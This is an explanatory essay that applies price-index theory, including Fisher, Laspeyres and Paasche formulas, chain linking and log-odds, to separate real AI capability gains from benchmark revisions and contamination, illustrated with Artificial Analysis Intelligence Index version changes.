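# Deflating benchmark scores: can a price index separate real capability gains from easier tasks and contamination?

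## What benchmark scores and price indexes measure

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring a model's work on them. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, buyers use them to choose between models, and researchers use them to track how fast AI is improving. Tracking progress this way works only if scores from different years mean the same thing. Often they don't, because test-makers replace easy tasks with harder ones and test questions end up in models' training text. Economists face a similar problem. When spending rises, higher prices may account for part of the increase, so statisticians divide spending by a price index to measure the change in how much people bought.

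The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a single number out of 100 that it computes from about ten benchmarks. In late 2025 the leading model scored 73 on it, according to VentureBeat. In September 2026 the leading score was 53, which Artificial Analysis reported for two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. (By November a later Claude model had reached 65, on yet another mix of tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.)

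CritPt, a set of unpublished research-level physics problems, gives some idea of how much the models had improved. In January 2026 the best score on it was 11.5%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on a revised version, which consisted of the 40 questions left after the company removed 30 that seven leading models had solved in every attempt. The revised version also came with a code-execution tool, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. The tool may account for some of the rise, but probably not most of it.

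The test had changed. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) listed the ten benchmarks that made up the index in November 2025. Only three were still in it the following September, one of them in a corrected version, and those three carried a quarter of the weight. The effect is clearer in the scores of a single model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026), citing an Artificial Analysis post, gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on 1 September 2026. Later that month, after two revisions of the index, the same model scored 53.

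### Tasks, scores and composite indexes

A task is a piece of work whose result a person or program can check. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, and automatic tests determine whether each attempt succeeds. The score is the share of attempts that succeed. GPT-6 Astra's 59.1% corresponds to 117 successes in 198 attempts.

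A benchmark score depends on the marking rule as much as on the tasks, so a model can have two different but correct scores on the same tasks. On AutomationBench-AA, a benchmark of office workflows such as updating customer records across several applications, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% under a rule that gives partial credit for each objective met, and 41.6% when only fully completed workflows count.

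A composite index is a weighted average of benchmark scores:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is a score and the weights w add up to one. In the version that Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026, coding makes up a quarter of the index and consists of two benchmarks: FrontierCode 2.0, with 15% of the total weight, and Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 10%. GPT-6 Astra scored 42% on the first. Taking its September result of 59.1% on the second, its coding value comes to 0.6 × 42 + 0.4 × 59.1, or about 49, and coding contributes about 12 of the 57 points it scored overall.

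Some of the index's components are not percentages. AA-Briefcase, which tests long office projects, produces an Elo rating, as used in chess, which rises when a model's work beats another model's in a head-to-head comparison. To include this rating in an average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 enters the index as 0.656. With a divisor of 2,500, the same performance would have entered as 0.525.

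A model's score also depends on its settings. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the October index at its lowest effort setting, which uses little computation per task, and 58 at its highest. All of these published figures are nominal scores, meaning scores on whatever tasks and under whatever conditions the tester used at the time.

Test-makers have good reason to keep changing the tasks, because a benchmark can't distinguish the leading models once they all score near the top. Researchers call this saturation, and the blogger datamager puts the threshold at about 90%. Three of the tests that Artificial Analysis dropped in January 2026 were saturated, according to the article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. On one of them, a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 had scored 96.88% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview 96.68%. Such a small gap is very little evidence of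 which model is better at mathematics, and neither had much room to improve its score.

### Three reasons a score can change

A model's capability is what it can do on tasks of a given kind, including tasks it has never encountered. If capability rises and everything else stays the same, the score rises. The real gain is the part of a score change that comes from higher capability.

Difficulty is how hard the test is for a model of fixed capability. Harder questions raise it, and so do stricter conditions, which are easier to overlook. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis extended the time limit for running programs in one coding benchmark, SciCode, from 60 seconds to 300 because correct but slow programs had been failing. This made the test slightly easier without changing the questions. A month earlier, the company had switched to newer AI models for grading some of the answers, which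 raised one model's index score by 2.7 points, the largest increase for any model (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Contamination is exposure to test material, or close equivalents, that raises a score without an equal rise in ability on unseen tasks. A model trained on a public benchmark's questions and answers can reproduce some of them. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives this as one possible reason for the near-perfect scores on the tests that Artificial Analysis dropped. Private tests are the usual defence. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in early September, it doubled the weight of tests with hidden questions or answers to 40%, explicitly to prevent gaming. By October, that weight had reached 60%.

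The three can offset one another. A score that stays flat for a year is consistent with either no progress or a large real gain on a much harder test. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka dates every copy of the Intelligence Index he republishes because scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 66 to 53 when the index was revised. The model was the same both times, so a change in capability cannot explain the 13-point drop. The revisions made the tasks harder and shifted weight from public tests to private ones, whose share of the index rose from 20% to 45%. Some of the drop may come from the harder tasks, and some may come from the loss of an advantage the model had on familiar public questions. The two totals are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

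### Nominal values, real values and the basket

A nominal value is an amount of money in the prices of its time. A real value is that amount adjusted for price changes, so that it reflects only quantities of goods. If a worker's monthly pay rises from 2,000 to 2,200 while prices rise by 10%, nominal pay is up 10% but real pay is unchanged, since 2,200 ÷ 1.10 = 2,000.

The 10% in that calculation needs a measurement of its own, because thousands of prices move at once and in different directions. Statisticians draw up a list of goods with a quantity for each, the basket, and work out what it costs at the prices of two periods. The later cost divided by the earlier cost is the price index. For consumer prices the basket holds food, transport, clothing, health care and the other things households typically buy, and Modern Diplomacy's *New manual helps countries measure inflation by tracking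 prices of goods* (2020) describes the result in terms of what a household would need to spend to keep its consumption at the same level. (Economists have a theory of the cost of living that gives "the same level" an exact sense.)

A price index is the cost of a basket divided by the cost of the same basket at earlier prices. Dividing the change in a money value, such as a wage or a household's spending, by that index gives the real change. An index used this way is called a deflator.

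Suppose a household buys only bread and cinema tickets.

| | Price, year 0 | Quantity, year 0 | Price, year 1 | Quantity, year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread (loaves) | 2 | 50 | 3 | 40 |
| Cinema (tickets) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 18 |

The household spends 200 in year 0 and 300 in year 1, so its nominal spending has grown by a factor of 1.5. The price of bread has risen by half, the price of a film ticket has stayed the same, and the household has shifted from bread to films. How much prices have risen for the household depends on which year's shopping list one uses. Let p₀ and p₁ be the prices in the two years, q₀ and q₁ the quantities, and Σ the sum over all goods.

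The Laspeyres index prices the old basket:

Σp₁q₀ ÷ Σp₀q₀ = (3 × 50 + 10 × 10) ÷ (2 × 50 + 10 × 10) = 250 ÷ 200 = 1.25

The Paasche index prices the new one:

Σp₁q₁ ÷ Σp₀q₁ = (3 × 40 + 10 × 18) ÷ (2 × 40 + 10 × 18) = 300 ÷ 260 = 1.154

The Laspeyres figure is higher because the old basket holds more of the good that became expensive. Price statisticians often see this, since people tend to buy less of what has gone up in price. Deflating by the Laspeyres index gives a real growth factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.20, and deflating by the Paasche index gives 1.5 ÷ 1.154 = 1.30, so the household is 20% better supplied than before by the first index and 30% by the second.

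*CPI Theory Chapter 1 Introduction* (2023) argues that each basket is as representative as the other, which makes a symmetric average of the two results a sensible estimate. The Fisher index is their geometric mean:

√(1.25 × 1.154) = 1.201

By this measure prices rose about 20%, and real spending rose by 1.5 ÷ 1.201 = 1.249, or about 25%.

Official price indexes are usually less symmetric, because data on current purchases take time to collect. Canada's consumer price index uses a fixed-basket formula of the Laspeyres type, according to Statistics Canada's *The Canadian Consumer Price Index Reference Paper*. To calculate it, statisticians first average the prices of similar products in one area, without using quantities, and then combine the resulting indexes with weights. The Intelligence Index is built in much the same way. It averages task results into benchmark scores, then combines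 those scores into a weighted total.

### Fisher's two tests

The formula is named after the American economist Irving Fisher, who argued for it in *The making of index numbers* (1922). Fisher had practical uses in mind. According to Dimand, he persuaded the company Remington Rand to issue a bond in the 1920s with payments tied to an index, and he tied his own secretary's weekly pay to one as well. An index that shifts with the choice of basket is a problem for such uses, because somebody gains or loses money depending on which basket is chosen.

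He chose a formula by listing properties that any good index should have and checking which candidates had them. Cruz e Silva and Almeida (2020), in *The making of index numbers in the early 1920s*, call this the axiomatic or test approach. Two of the tests matter most here.

The time-reversal test requires that an index calculated forwards, multiplied by the same index calculated backwards, equals 1. For example, if prices double between year 0 and year 1, they halve going from year 1 to year 0, and 2 × ½ = 1. The Laspeyres index fails this test. Calculated backwards, it starts from year 1 and so uses the year 1 basket, which gives 260 ÷ 300 = 0.867. Multiplying this by the forward figure of 1.25 gives 1.083, so the index shows 8% inflation even though prices have returned to their starting level. The Paasche index errs in the opposite direction, with a product of 0.923. The Fisher index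 passes, because its forward and backward figures, 1.201 and 0.833, multiply to exactly 1 before rounding.

A formula that fails this test can be repaired by taking the geometric mean of the forward index and the inverse of the backward index. For the Laspeyres formula, the inverse of the backward index is 1 ÷ 0.867 = 1.154, which is the Paasche index, so the repaired formula is the Fisher index. Diewert (2020) calls this repair Fisher's rectification procedure in a paper on the simpler indexes that statistical offices use when they have prices but no quantities.

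The factor-reversal test, which concerns deflation directly, requires that a price index multiplied by its matching quantity index equal the change in total spending. The quantity index uses the same formula as the price index, with prices and quantities swapped. For the household, the Laspeyres quantity index values both years' purchases at the old prices, which gives 260 ÷ 200 = 1.30. The Laspeyres pair fails the test because 1.25 × 1.30 = 1.625, while spending rose only by a factor of 1.5. The Fisher pair passes, with a quantity index of 1.249 and a product of 1.201 × 1.249 = 1.5.

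Deflation leaves a quantity index whether or not the formula passes, but the quantity index is built in the same way as the price index only if the formula passes. Dividing 1.5 by the Laspeyres price index, for example, gave 1.20, which is the Paasche quantity index, though the person doing the division may not have meant to choose it. Diewert (2020) notes that choosing a price index also determines its companion quantity index, and judges that Fisher's formula seems to satisfy more reasonable tests than any other formula for comparing two periods.

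Agreement came slowly on Fisher's proposal to use one ideal formula for all purposes. Cruz e Silva and Almeida found that only one of the leading authorities, Correa Walsh, took his side in the debate of 1920. Fisher's index also does not always pass the circular test, which extends time reversal to three periods. The test requires that the changes from year 0 to year 1, from year 1 to year 2, and from year 2 back to year 0 multiply to 1. In notes from July 1923, Fisher (1923) called the circular test unsound and time reversal fundamentally important.

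### Goods that appear, vanish or improve

These formulas all assume that both goods are on sale in both years, but shops stop selling some products, start selling others, and offer new versions of the rest. Statisticians have three main ways to handle these changes.

Chain linking joins successive versions of an index using something measured on both. Suppose the price of an old basket rose by a factor of 1.20 from 2020 to 2025, and the price of a new basket rose by a factor of 1.05 from 2025 to 2026. The linked index for the whole period is 1.20 × 1.05 = 1.26. Neither basket covers all six years, so the calculation depends on statisticians having priced both in 2025.

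Linking introduces error because the Fisher index fails the circular test. Suppose the price of bread returns to 2 in year 2, tickets stay at 10, and the household now buys 70 loaves and 10 tickets. Every price is the same as in year 0, so a direct comparison gives an index of exactly 1. But the Fisher index from year 1 to year 2 is 0.819, so the chained index is 1.201 × 0.819 = 0.984, which shows a 1.6% fall that didn't happen. Such errors can accumulate over many links.

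A matched-model comparison uses only items that were on sale in identical form in both periods. If a shop sold six kinds of phone in January and still sells four of them in December, the statistician compares the prices of those four. This method is attractive because nobody has to judge whether a new phone is better than an old one. But manufacturers often change prices when they replace a model, and a matched comparison leaves out those changes. The matched items also become fewer and less typical over time.

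A hedonic index adjusts prices directly for changes in quality. The statistician collects the prices of many laptops along with their memory, speed and screen size, and uses regression to estimate how much each feature adds to the price. Suppose last year's laptop cost 1,000, its successor costs 1,100, and the regression estimates that the successor's extra memory adds 150 to its price. A laptop of last year's quality would then cost about 950 today, so the price at constant quality has fallen by 5%, although the shop price has risen by 10%. This method works to the extent that the listed features capture what buyers care about. If the new laptop is also more reliable but reliability wasn't recorded, the index won't account for that improvement.

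Deflating benchmark scores in the same way would mean treating 73 and 53 as nominal values and dividing out changes in the test. In the household's case, anyone could see the price of a loaf and count the loaves. A benchmark tester sees only the equivalent of the totals, 200 and 300, because a score depends on the model and the test together and neither is measured separately. Nothing in the household's table corresponds to contamination. The question is whether other evidence can fill in the missing values well enough to build a deflator, and whether the deflated score would then measure capability.

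## Putting benchmark scores into Fisher's formula

The household's spending was the sum of price times quantity for each good. A benchmark score has the same form. If half the tasks on a test are easy and a model solves 80% of them, it earns 40 points. If it also solves 20% of the hard half, it earns another 10, for a score of 50. In symbols, the score is Σwr, where w is the share of each kind of task in the test and r is the model's success rate on that kind.

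Economists use Fisher's formula to divide out changes in prices and keep changes in quantities. A tester wants to divide out changes in the test and keep changes in what models can do, so the shares replace prices and the success rates replace quantities.

| Price statistics | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Good | Kind of task |
| Price | Share of that kind in the test |
| Quantity | Success rate on that kind |
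| Total spending | Headline score |
| Price index (the deflator) | Mix index |
| Quantity index (the real change) | Capability index |

Energy economists have used this algebra for years. The energy that a country's factories use per dollar of output is an average over industries, weighted by each industry's share of output. *A Note on the Fisher Ideal Index Decomposition for Structural Change* (Boyd and Roop, 2004) applied Fisher's formula to US manufacturing. Between 1983 and 1988, the use of energy other than electricity fell by 15% per dollar of output. It fell by 25% within industries, but a recovery in heavy industry pushed the average up by 13% (0.75 × 1.13 ≈ 0.85). Boyd and Roop put the shares in the place of quantities, the reverse of the table above, but the results are the same because Fisher's formula treats prices and quantities symmetrically. Only the proportions matter, so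 a test of 60 tasks and a test of 600 give the same index if their shares are equal.

### Two models and two tests

Suppose an older model, A, solves 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and a newer model, B, solves 90% and 40%. Between the two releases, the test-maker changes the mix of tasks from half easy and half hard to 20% easy and 80% hard.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Old test (50/50) | New test (20/80) |
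|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 50 | 32 |
| Model B | 90% | 40% | 65 | 50 |

The published scores are 50 for A on the old test and 50 for B on the new one, so they show no progress, even though B is better at both kinds of task.

The capability index compares the two models on one mix:

old mix: 65 ÷ 50 = 1.30

new mix: 50 ÷ 32 = 1.56

Fisher: √(1.30 × 1.56) = 1.43

The mix index compares the two tests for one model:

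with A's success rates: 32 ÷ 50 = 0.64

with B's success rates: 50 ÷ 65 = 0.77

Fisher: √(0.64 × 0.77) = 0.70

The nominal change is 50 ÷ 50 = 1.00, and dividing it by the deflator of 0.70 gives a real gain of 1.43. The factor-reversal test holds, since 1.43 × 0.70 = 1.00. It fails for the Laspeyres pair, where 1.30 × 0.64 = 0.83 leaves part of the change unexplained. Energy researchers call this part the residual, and Boyd and Roop cite a review that found it was sometimes much larger than the explained part.

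The value 1.43 means that B scores about 43% higher than A on the same tasks, averaged over the two mixes. It is harder to tell whether a ratio of success rates measures capability at all.

The new mix gives the higher capability index here, whereas in the household example the old basket gave the higher price index. This is because B's success rate doubled on hard tasks but rose by only an eighth on easy ones, and the test-maker moved weight towards the hard tasks. The pattern is probably common, since test-makers add the kinds of task that models mostly fail, and a low success rate can rise by a larger factor than a high one.

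One can also express the split in points. Haltiwanger, Jarmin and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted Unit Value Index*, decompose changes in the average selling price of a group of products, which rises when prices rise but also when customers switch to more expensive ones. Applied to the example, their formula gives B 15 points for its higher success rates and subtracts 15 for the change of mix. With the new shares as the base, both figures are 18. Their decomposition also has a term for products that enter or leave the market. Benchmarks need one too, because revisions often drop one test and add another that no earlier model has taken.

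### Old mix or new mix

B beats A at both kinds of task, so the choice of mix affects only the size of the gain. With other models, changing the mix can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose a model C solves 70% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones. On the old mix it scores 47.5 against A's 50, a loss of 5%. On the new mix it scores 34 against A's 32, a gain of 6%. Fisher's formula gives 1.005, or almost no difference, which hides that C is worse at easy tasks and better at hard ones.

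Statisticians have the same trouble with the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a standard way of splitting a difference between two groups into parts. For example, it might split a gap in death rates between two hospitals into a part due to the patients and a part due to the care. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) showed that the conclusion can reverse depending on which group is the reference, and that not all reversals are due to small samples, poorly specified models or contrived numbers. A tester who reports a Fisher figure should therefore also report the two figures it combines.

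The argument for averaging them anyway comes from the test approach. *Axiomatic and Stochastic Approaches to Index Number Theory*, a chapter in an IMF price-statistics manual, lists 20 properties that a price index might reasonably have and proves that only the Fisher index has all of them. One is the identity test, which requires the index to equal 1 if every price is the same in both periods, whatever happened to quantities. Laspeyres proposed it in 1871 to discredit a rival index, the ratio of average prices. The benchmark equivalent is that a model compared with itself should show no change in capability. A ratio of headline scores fails this test, because model A's own score drops from 50 to 32 when the task mix changes. The Fisher capability index passes because each of its two parts holds the mix constant.

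The factor-reversal test is more controversial. *Testing the Product Test* (Brea, Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell, 2011) quotes Fisher's aim of finding a formula that would correctly "factor" any change in total value, but the IMF chapter notes that many researchers have objected to this. Even if a formula works well for both prices and quantities, the two results need not multiply to the change in the total. The weaker product test allows the two indexes to have different formulas. Pairing 1.30 with 0.77 passes it, and so does pairing 1.56 with 0.64. The exact product of 1.00 is therefore convenient for bookkeeping, but it isn't evidence that 1.43 is closer to the truth than 1.30 or 1.56.

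The formula also works only for changes. The IMF chapter proves that with more than one good, no rule can split a single period's spending into a price level that depends only on prices and a quantity level that depends only on quantities. The same problem arises with benchmarks. On a test with only easy tasks, a model's score is its easy success rate, so its capability level would have to be proportional to that rate. By the same reasoning, a test with only hard tasks would require it to be proportional to the hard success rate. Those rates are 80% and 20% for A and 90% and 40% for B, so no single measure of capability can be proportional to both. A tester therefore can't extract a capability component from a score of 50 without a second score to compare it with.

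### Adding contamination

Now suppose some of the new test's questions leaked into B's training text, and B's published score is 60. On a twin test set, which matches the public one in content and difficulty but is new to B, it scores 50. The contamination factor is 60 ÷ 50 = 1.20. The nominal change from A's published score to B's is also 60 ÷ 50 = 1.20, and it splits into three factors:

nominal change = mix index × contamination factor × capability index

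1.20 = 0.70 × 1.20 × 1.43

The deflator is now 0.70 × 1.20 = 0.84, and dividing 1.20 by it gives the same real gain as before, 43%. The harder mix had hidden this gain, and contamination raised the score above its old level. A critic who knew only about the leak might wrongly conclude that B's 20% improvement was fake and that there had been no progress.

The identity assumes that A's score was clean. If it wasn't, the formula should use B's contamination factor divided by A's, so contamination that is equally strong in both periods cancels out. For example, if leaked questions had raised both models' scores by a factor of 1.20, the published scores would be 60 and 60. The ratio of the contamination factors would be 1, and the nominal change of 1.00 would again equal 0.70 × 1.00 × 1.43.

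The three factors are less independent than the formula suggests. Suppose the leak adds ten percentage points to B's success rate on each kind of task, so that B solves 100% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones. B's score on the new mix then rises from 50 to 60, a factor of 1.20. On the old mix it would rise from 65 to 75, a factor of 1.15. The contamination factor therefore depends on the mix even when the leak affects all tasks equally, and the leak probably doesn't. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contamination leaves more of the valid signal in hard questions than in easy ones.

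Energy economists have a symmetric formula for three or more factors, the generalised Fisher index. *Energy decomposition analysis* (2008) traces it to a formula that Lloyd Shapley derived in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among its players. The index in effect averages over every order in which the factors could have changed. If exposure would add ten points to either model's success rate on either kind of task, the index gives 0.72 for mix, 1.21 for contamination and 1.37 for capability. But the calculation requires the score A would have had with contamination, which a tester could find only by training a copy of A on the leaked questions. The simpler identity is more practical, but it measures contamination only on the new mix.

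### What a tester has to measure

The published scores in this example are 50 and 60. To get from them to 1.43, a tester needs three more results:

- A's score on the new tasks (32), which shows how much harder the new test is for an unchanged model.
- B's score on the old tasks (65), which shows how far ahead B is on the mix that A faced.
- B's score on unseen twins of the new public tasks (50), which shows how much of the 60 came from exposure.

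To run A on the new tasks, the tester needs access to A under its original settings, but developers withdraw old models. Such a result does exist for Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 66 on the old tasks and 53 on the new ones. The ratio is 0.80, though it may reflect contamination as well as a difference in difficulty.

B's score on the old tasks is easier to obtain but less trustworthy, because those tasks have been public the longest. If exposure to them raised the score from 65 to 75, the capability index on the old mix would be 1.50 instead of 1.30, and the Fisher figure would be 1.53. A careful tester would therefore want twins of the old test as well.

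Sampling error also matters more than it does for a single score. If the new test has 200 tasks, chance in the selection of tasks gives A's score of 32 a margin of about 5.5 points either way. That alone could move the new-mix figure of 1.56 to anywhere between about 1.3 and 1.9.

If a test-maker publishes success rates for each kind of task, we can calculate A's score of 32 as 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 without running A again. This is valid only if hard tasks on the new test are as hard as those on the old one.

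The analogy with prices first breaks down here, because a shop records prices and quantities separately, while a benchmark run yields only their combined result. Composite indexes are a partial exception. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, which covers indexes for fields such as law and finance, lists the components of each index and their weights, so at that level anyone can see the shares and the scores separately. Each component score is still a combined result. If the success rate on hard coding tasks falls from 40% to 30%, the models may have become worse or the tasks harder, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

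### Other candidates for the part of price

The share of each kind of task is only one possible counterpart to price. The alternatives lead to different meanings of "real".

| In the place of price | A real gain is |
|---|---|
| Task mix | A higher success rate on the same mix of tasks |
| Difficulty | Success on tasks that other models find hard |
| Human working time | More hours of human work completed |
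| Cost of reaching a given score | The same result for less money |

Difficulty is the most direct choice, because it is what a tester wants to remove. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by modelling each score as an S-shaped function of capability minus difficulty, with one capability number per model and one difficulty number per benchmark. This is close to item response theory, the method behind many school tests. This method subtracts difficulty, so a real gain is a difference between two capability numbers, and Fisher's ratios have no role. The numbers also have no natural unit, so GPT-4's 1.60 and GPT-5's 2.65 mean little to anyone who doesn't know the scale.

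A tester could score each model by the hours of human work in the tasks it solves, since hours are a unit everyone understands. If an easy task takes a skilled person one hour and a hard task takes ten, B completes 1.75 times as much work as A on the old mix and 1.92 times as much on the new one, and the Fisher figure rises from 1.43 to 1.83. The models and their answers are the same, but the gain is larger because hard tasks, where B improved most, now count for more.

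The evaluation organisation METR uses human time differently. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Ho and colleagues found that their capability numbers predicted this measure well, with an R² of 0.85. By their formula, the 1.05-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 corresponds to a time horizon about 48 times as long. Both figures express the same gain, and neither is more correct. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which presents an index based on the same method, a contributor described METR's measure as easier to interpret but narrower, since it mainly reflects success at longer coding tasks.

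Money is the remaining candidate. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 freelance projects, such as product designs and data analyses, and recorded what each had cost when a human professional did it. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both completed 2.1% of the projects to a professional standard. But the projects that Sonnet 4.5 completed were worth $1,280 and those that Grok 4 completed were worth $858, so two models with equal scores differed by half in the value of their work. (Those were early results. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.)

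Another approach is to measure what it costs to reach a fixed score with AI, as *The Price of Progress* (2025) does. A real gain then means the same performance for less money, which can happen without any model becoming more capable. The size of the gain depends heavily on the test. The paper cites estimates by Erol and colleagues that the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems and by a factor of 3.23 on another.

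### The closest published work

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a Fisher-type deflator for benchmark scores. The nearest thing to a price index inside an AI benchmark is a measure that Mazeika and colleagues call autoflation. They add up the cost of completing each project in a fixed set in the cheapest way that works, whether by a person or by AI. Autoflation is the percentage by which this total falls below the cost of having people do everything. If three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 for people to complete, and an AI agent can complete only the first, for $10, the total falls from $1,000 to $910 and autoflation is 9%. Autoflation uses a fixed basket, as a Laspeyres index does, but it measures a change in the cost of work and doesn't correct benchmark scores.

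*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) takes a related approach in the opposite direction, using benchmark scores to hold quality constant in a price index for AI services. The scores are an input to the deflator, which is applied to prices rather than to the scores.

Machine-learning researchers have also developed ways to divide a change in a model's performance into parts. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) separates the effect of new kinds of input from the effect of a changed relationship between inputs and correct answers. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides the change into three parts: more of the harder examples, changed relationships between inputs and answers, and examples that were rare or absent in training. Both methods are similar to the mix index because they follow one unchanged model as its data change, but a deflator for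 benchmark scores has to handle a new model and a new test at the same time.

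## Holding difficulty constant when the tasks change

A tester can measure how much harder a test has become by running a frozen model, one whose weights do not change, on both the old and new versions. A tester can also use the scores of many models on many benchmarks to estimate the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, which works even for models that never took the same test. Researchers have tried both methods on the Intelligence Index.

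### Revisions of the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis publishes a version history that begins in January 2024. Some versions lasted for months, while version 2.1 lasted a single day in August 2025. These are the main changes since the end of version 3:

| Version | Start | Tests added or upgraded | Tests removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench |
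| 4.1 | June 2026 | New editions of Terminal-Bench, GDPval-AA and the customer-service test τ-Bench | IFBench |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam |

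The test conditions and weights also changed. Version 4.1 raised the number of turns a model could take on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, from 100 to 250. Version 4.2 cut that benchmark's weight from 20% of the index to 10%.

Two models are enough to connect version 3 to version 4.3. GPT-5.2 tied with Gemini 3 Pro at 73 on version 3, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported that it then led version 4.0 with 50. These figures are second-hand because Artificial Analysis no longer displays its old leaderboards, as datamager found. They are also slightly uncertain because *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives the second score as 51, and because the 73 is for GPT-5.2's "high" effort setting while the 50 is for "xhigh".

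Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on version 4.0 when the model launched on 9 June. A week later Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1, on which the model scored 60. In September the model scored 50 on version 4.3. All three scores are from the company's own pages.

Even here, "the same model" is not quite accurate, because Claude Fable 5 passes some requests that trigger its safety rules to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of the index's tasks at launch. A pair of models therefore stayed fixed, provided that Anthropic did not change the rule for switching between them.

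### Working the chain

The leading score on version 4.3 was 53. Chain linking converts it to the version 3 scale one revision at a time, using the ratio of a frozen model's scores on either side of each revision:

- version 4.3 to 4.1, by Claude Fable 5: 53 × 60/50 = 63.6
- version 4.1 to 4.0, by Claude Fable 5: 63.6 × 64.9/60 = 68.8
- version 4.0 to 3, by GPT-5.2: 68.8 × 73/50 = 100.4

The index stops at 100, so the result is impossible. Most of the published scores are whole numbers, so rounding alone could put the answer anywhere between about 97 and 104. But 97 would be hardly more believable, because version 3 included Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model in June 2026 scored 53%.

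Ratios fail here because they work only if a revision cuts every model's score by the same proportion. Converting scores back to the old version raises them all by the same proportion, which soon pushes high scores above 100. Log-odds avoid this because odds, the success rate divided by the failure rate, can grow without limit while the corresponding score stays below 100. A score of 53, for example, corresponds to odds of 53/47, or 1.13.

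Adding differences in log-odds is the same as multiplying ratios of odds. Claude Fable 5's odds were 50/50 on version 4.3 and 64.9/35.1 on version 4.0, a ratio of 1.85. GPT-5.2's were 50/50 on version 4.0 and 73/27 on version 3, a ratio of 2.70. The chain is then:

1.13 × 1.85 × 2.70 = 5.64

Odds of 5.64 correspond to a score of 5.64/6.64, or about 85%. That score is at least possible, but it depends on the assumption that each revision shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount.

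Linking by ratios and linking by log-odds give results 15 points apart on the version 3 scale, where the leading scores are close to the ceiling. On the version 4.0 scale they nearly agree, at 68.8 and 67.6 respectively. A tester who has to link scores should therefore express them on the scale of a version where the models being compared score in the middle of the range.

On that version GPT-5.2 scored 50, so the September leaders did 38% better by ratio. Dividing the nominal change, 53/73 or 0.73, by the deflator gives the same 1.38. The deflator is the product of the two models' falls, 50/73 × 50/64.9, or 0.53. If those falls correctly measure the change in the test, performance rose substantially even though the nominal score fell from 73 to 53.

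### Each model gives a different link

The chained score depends on which model links the two versions. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 73 on version 3 to 48 on version 4.0, keeping 66% of its score, while GPT-5.2 kept 68%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 on version 4.0 and at most 73, the top score, on version 3, so it kept at least 67%. These differences are small, and replacing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro would raise the chained score from 100.4 to 104.6.

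Later revisions affected models much more unevenly. The table below combines scores published by Artificial Analysis, including in its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), with scores from a copy of the version 4.0 leaderboard that MEO Advisors dated 7 June 2026.

| Model | v4.0 | v4.1 | v4.3 | v4.1 ÷ v4.0 | v4.3 ÷ v4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | 50 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
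| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | – | 0.91 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | – | 0.80 | – |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | 26 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 59 | 47 | – | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 51 | 38 | – | 0.75 |

MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Xiaomi, lost more than half of its score in two steps, while Claude Fable 5 lost less than a quarter. Assuming Artificial Analysis ran MiMo at the same settings each time, using it as the linking model would have converted the 53 on version 4.3 to 110 on the version 4.0 scale by ratios and 79 by log-odds. Using Claude Fable 5 gave 69 and 68. Log-odds keep the converted score below 100, but the result still depends on which model is used as the link.

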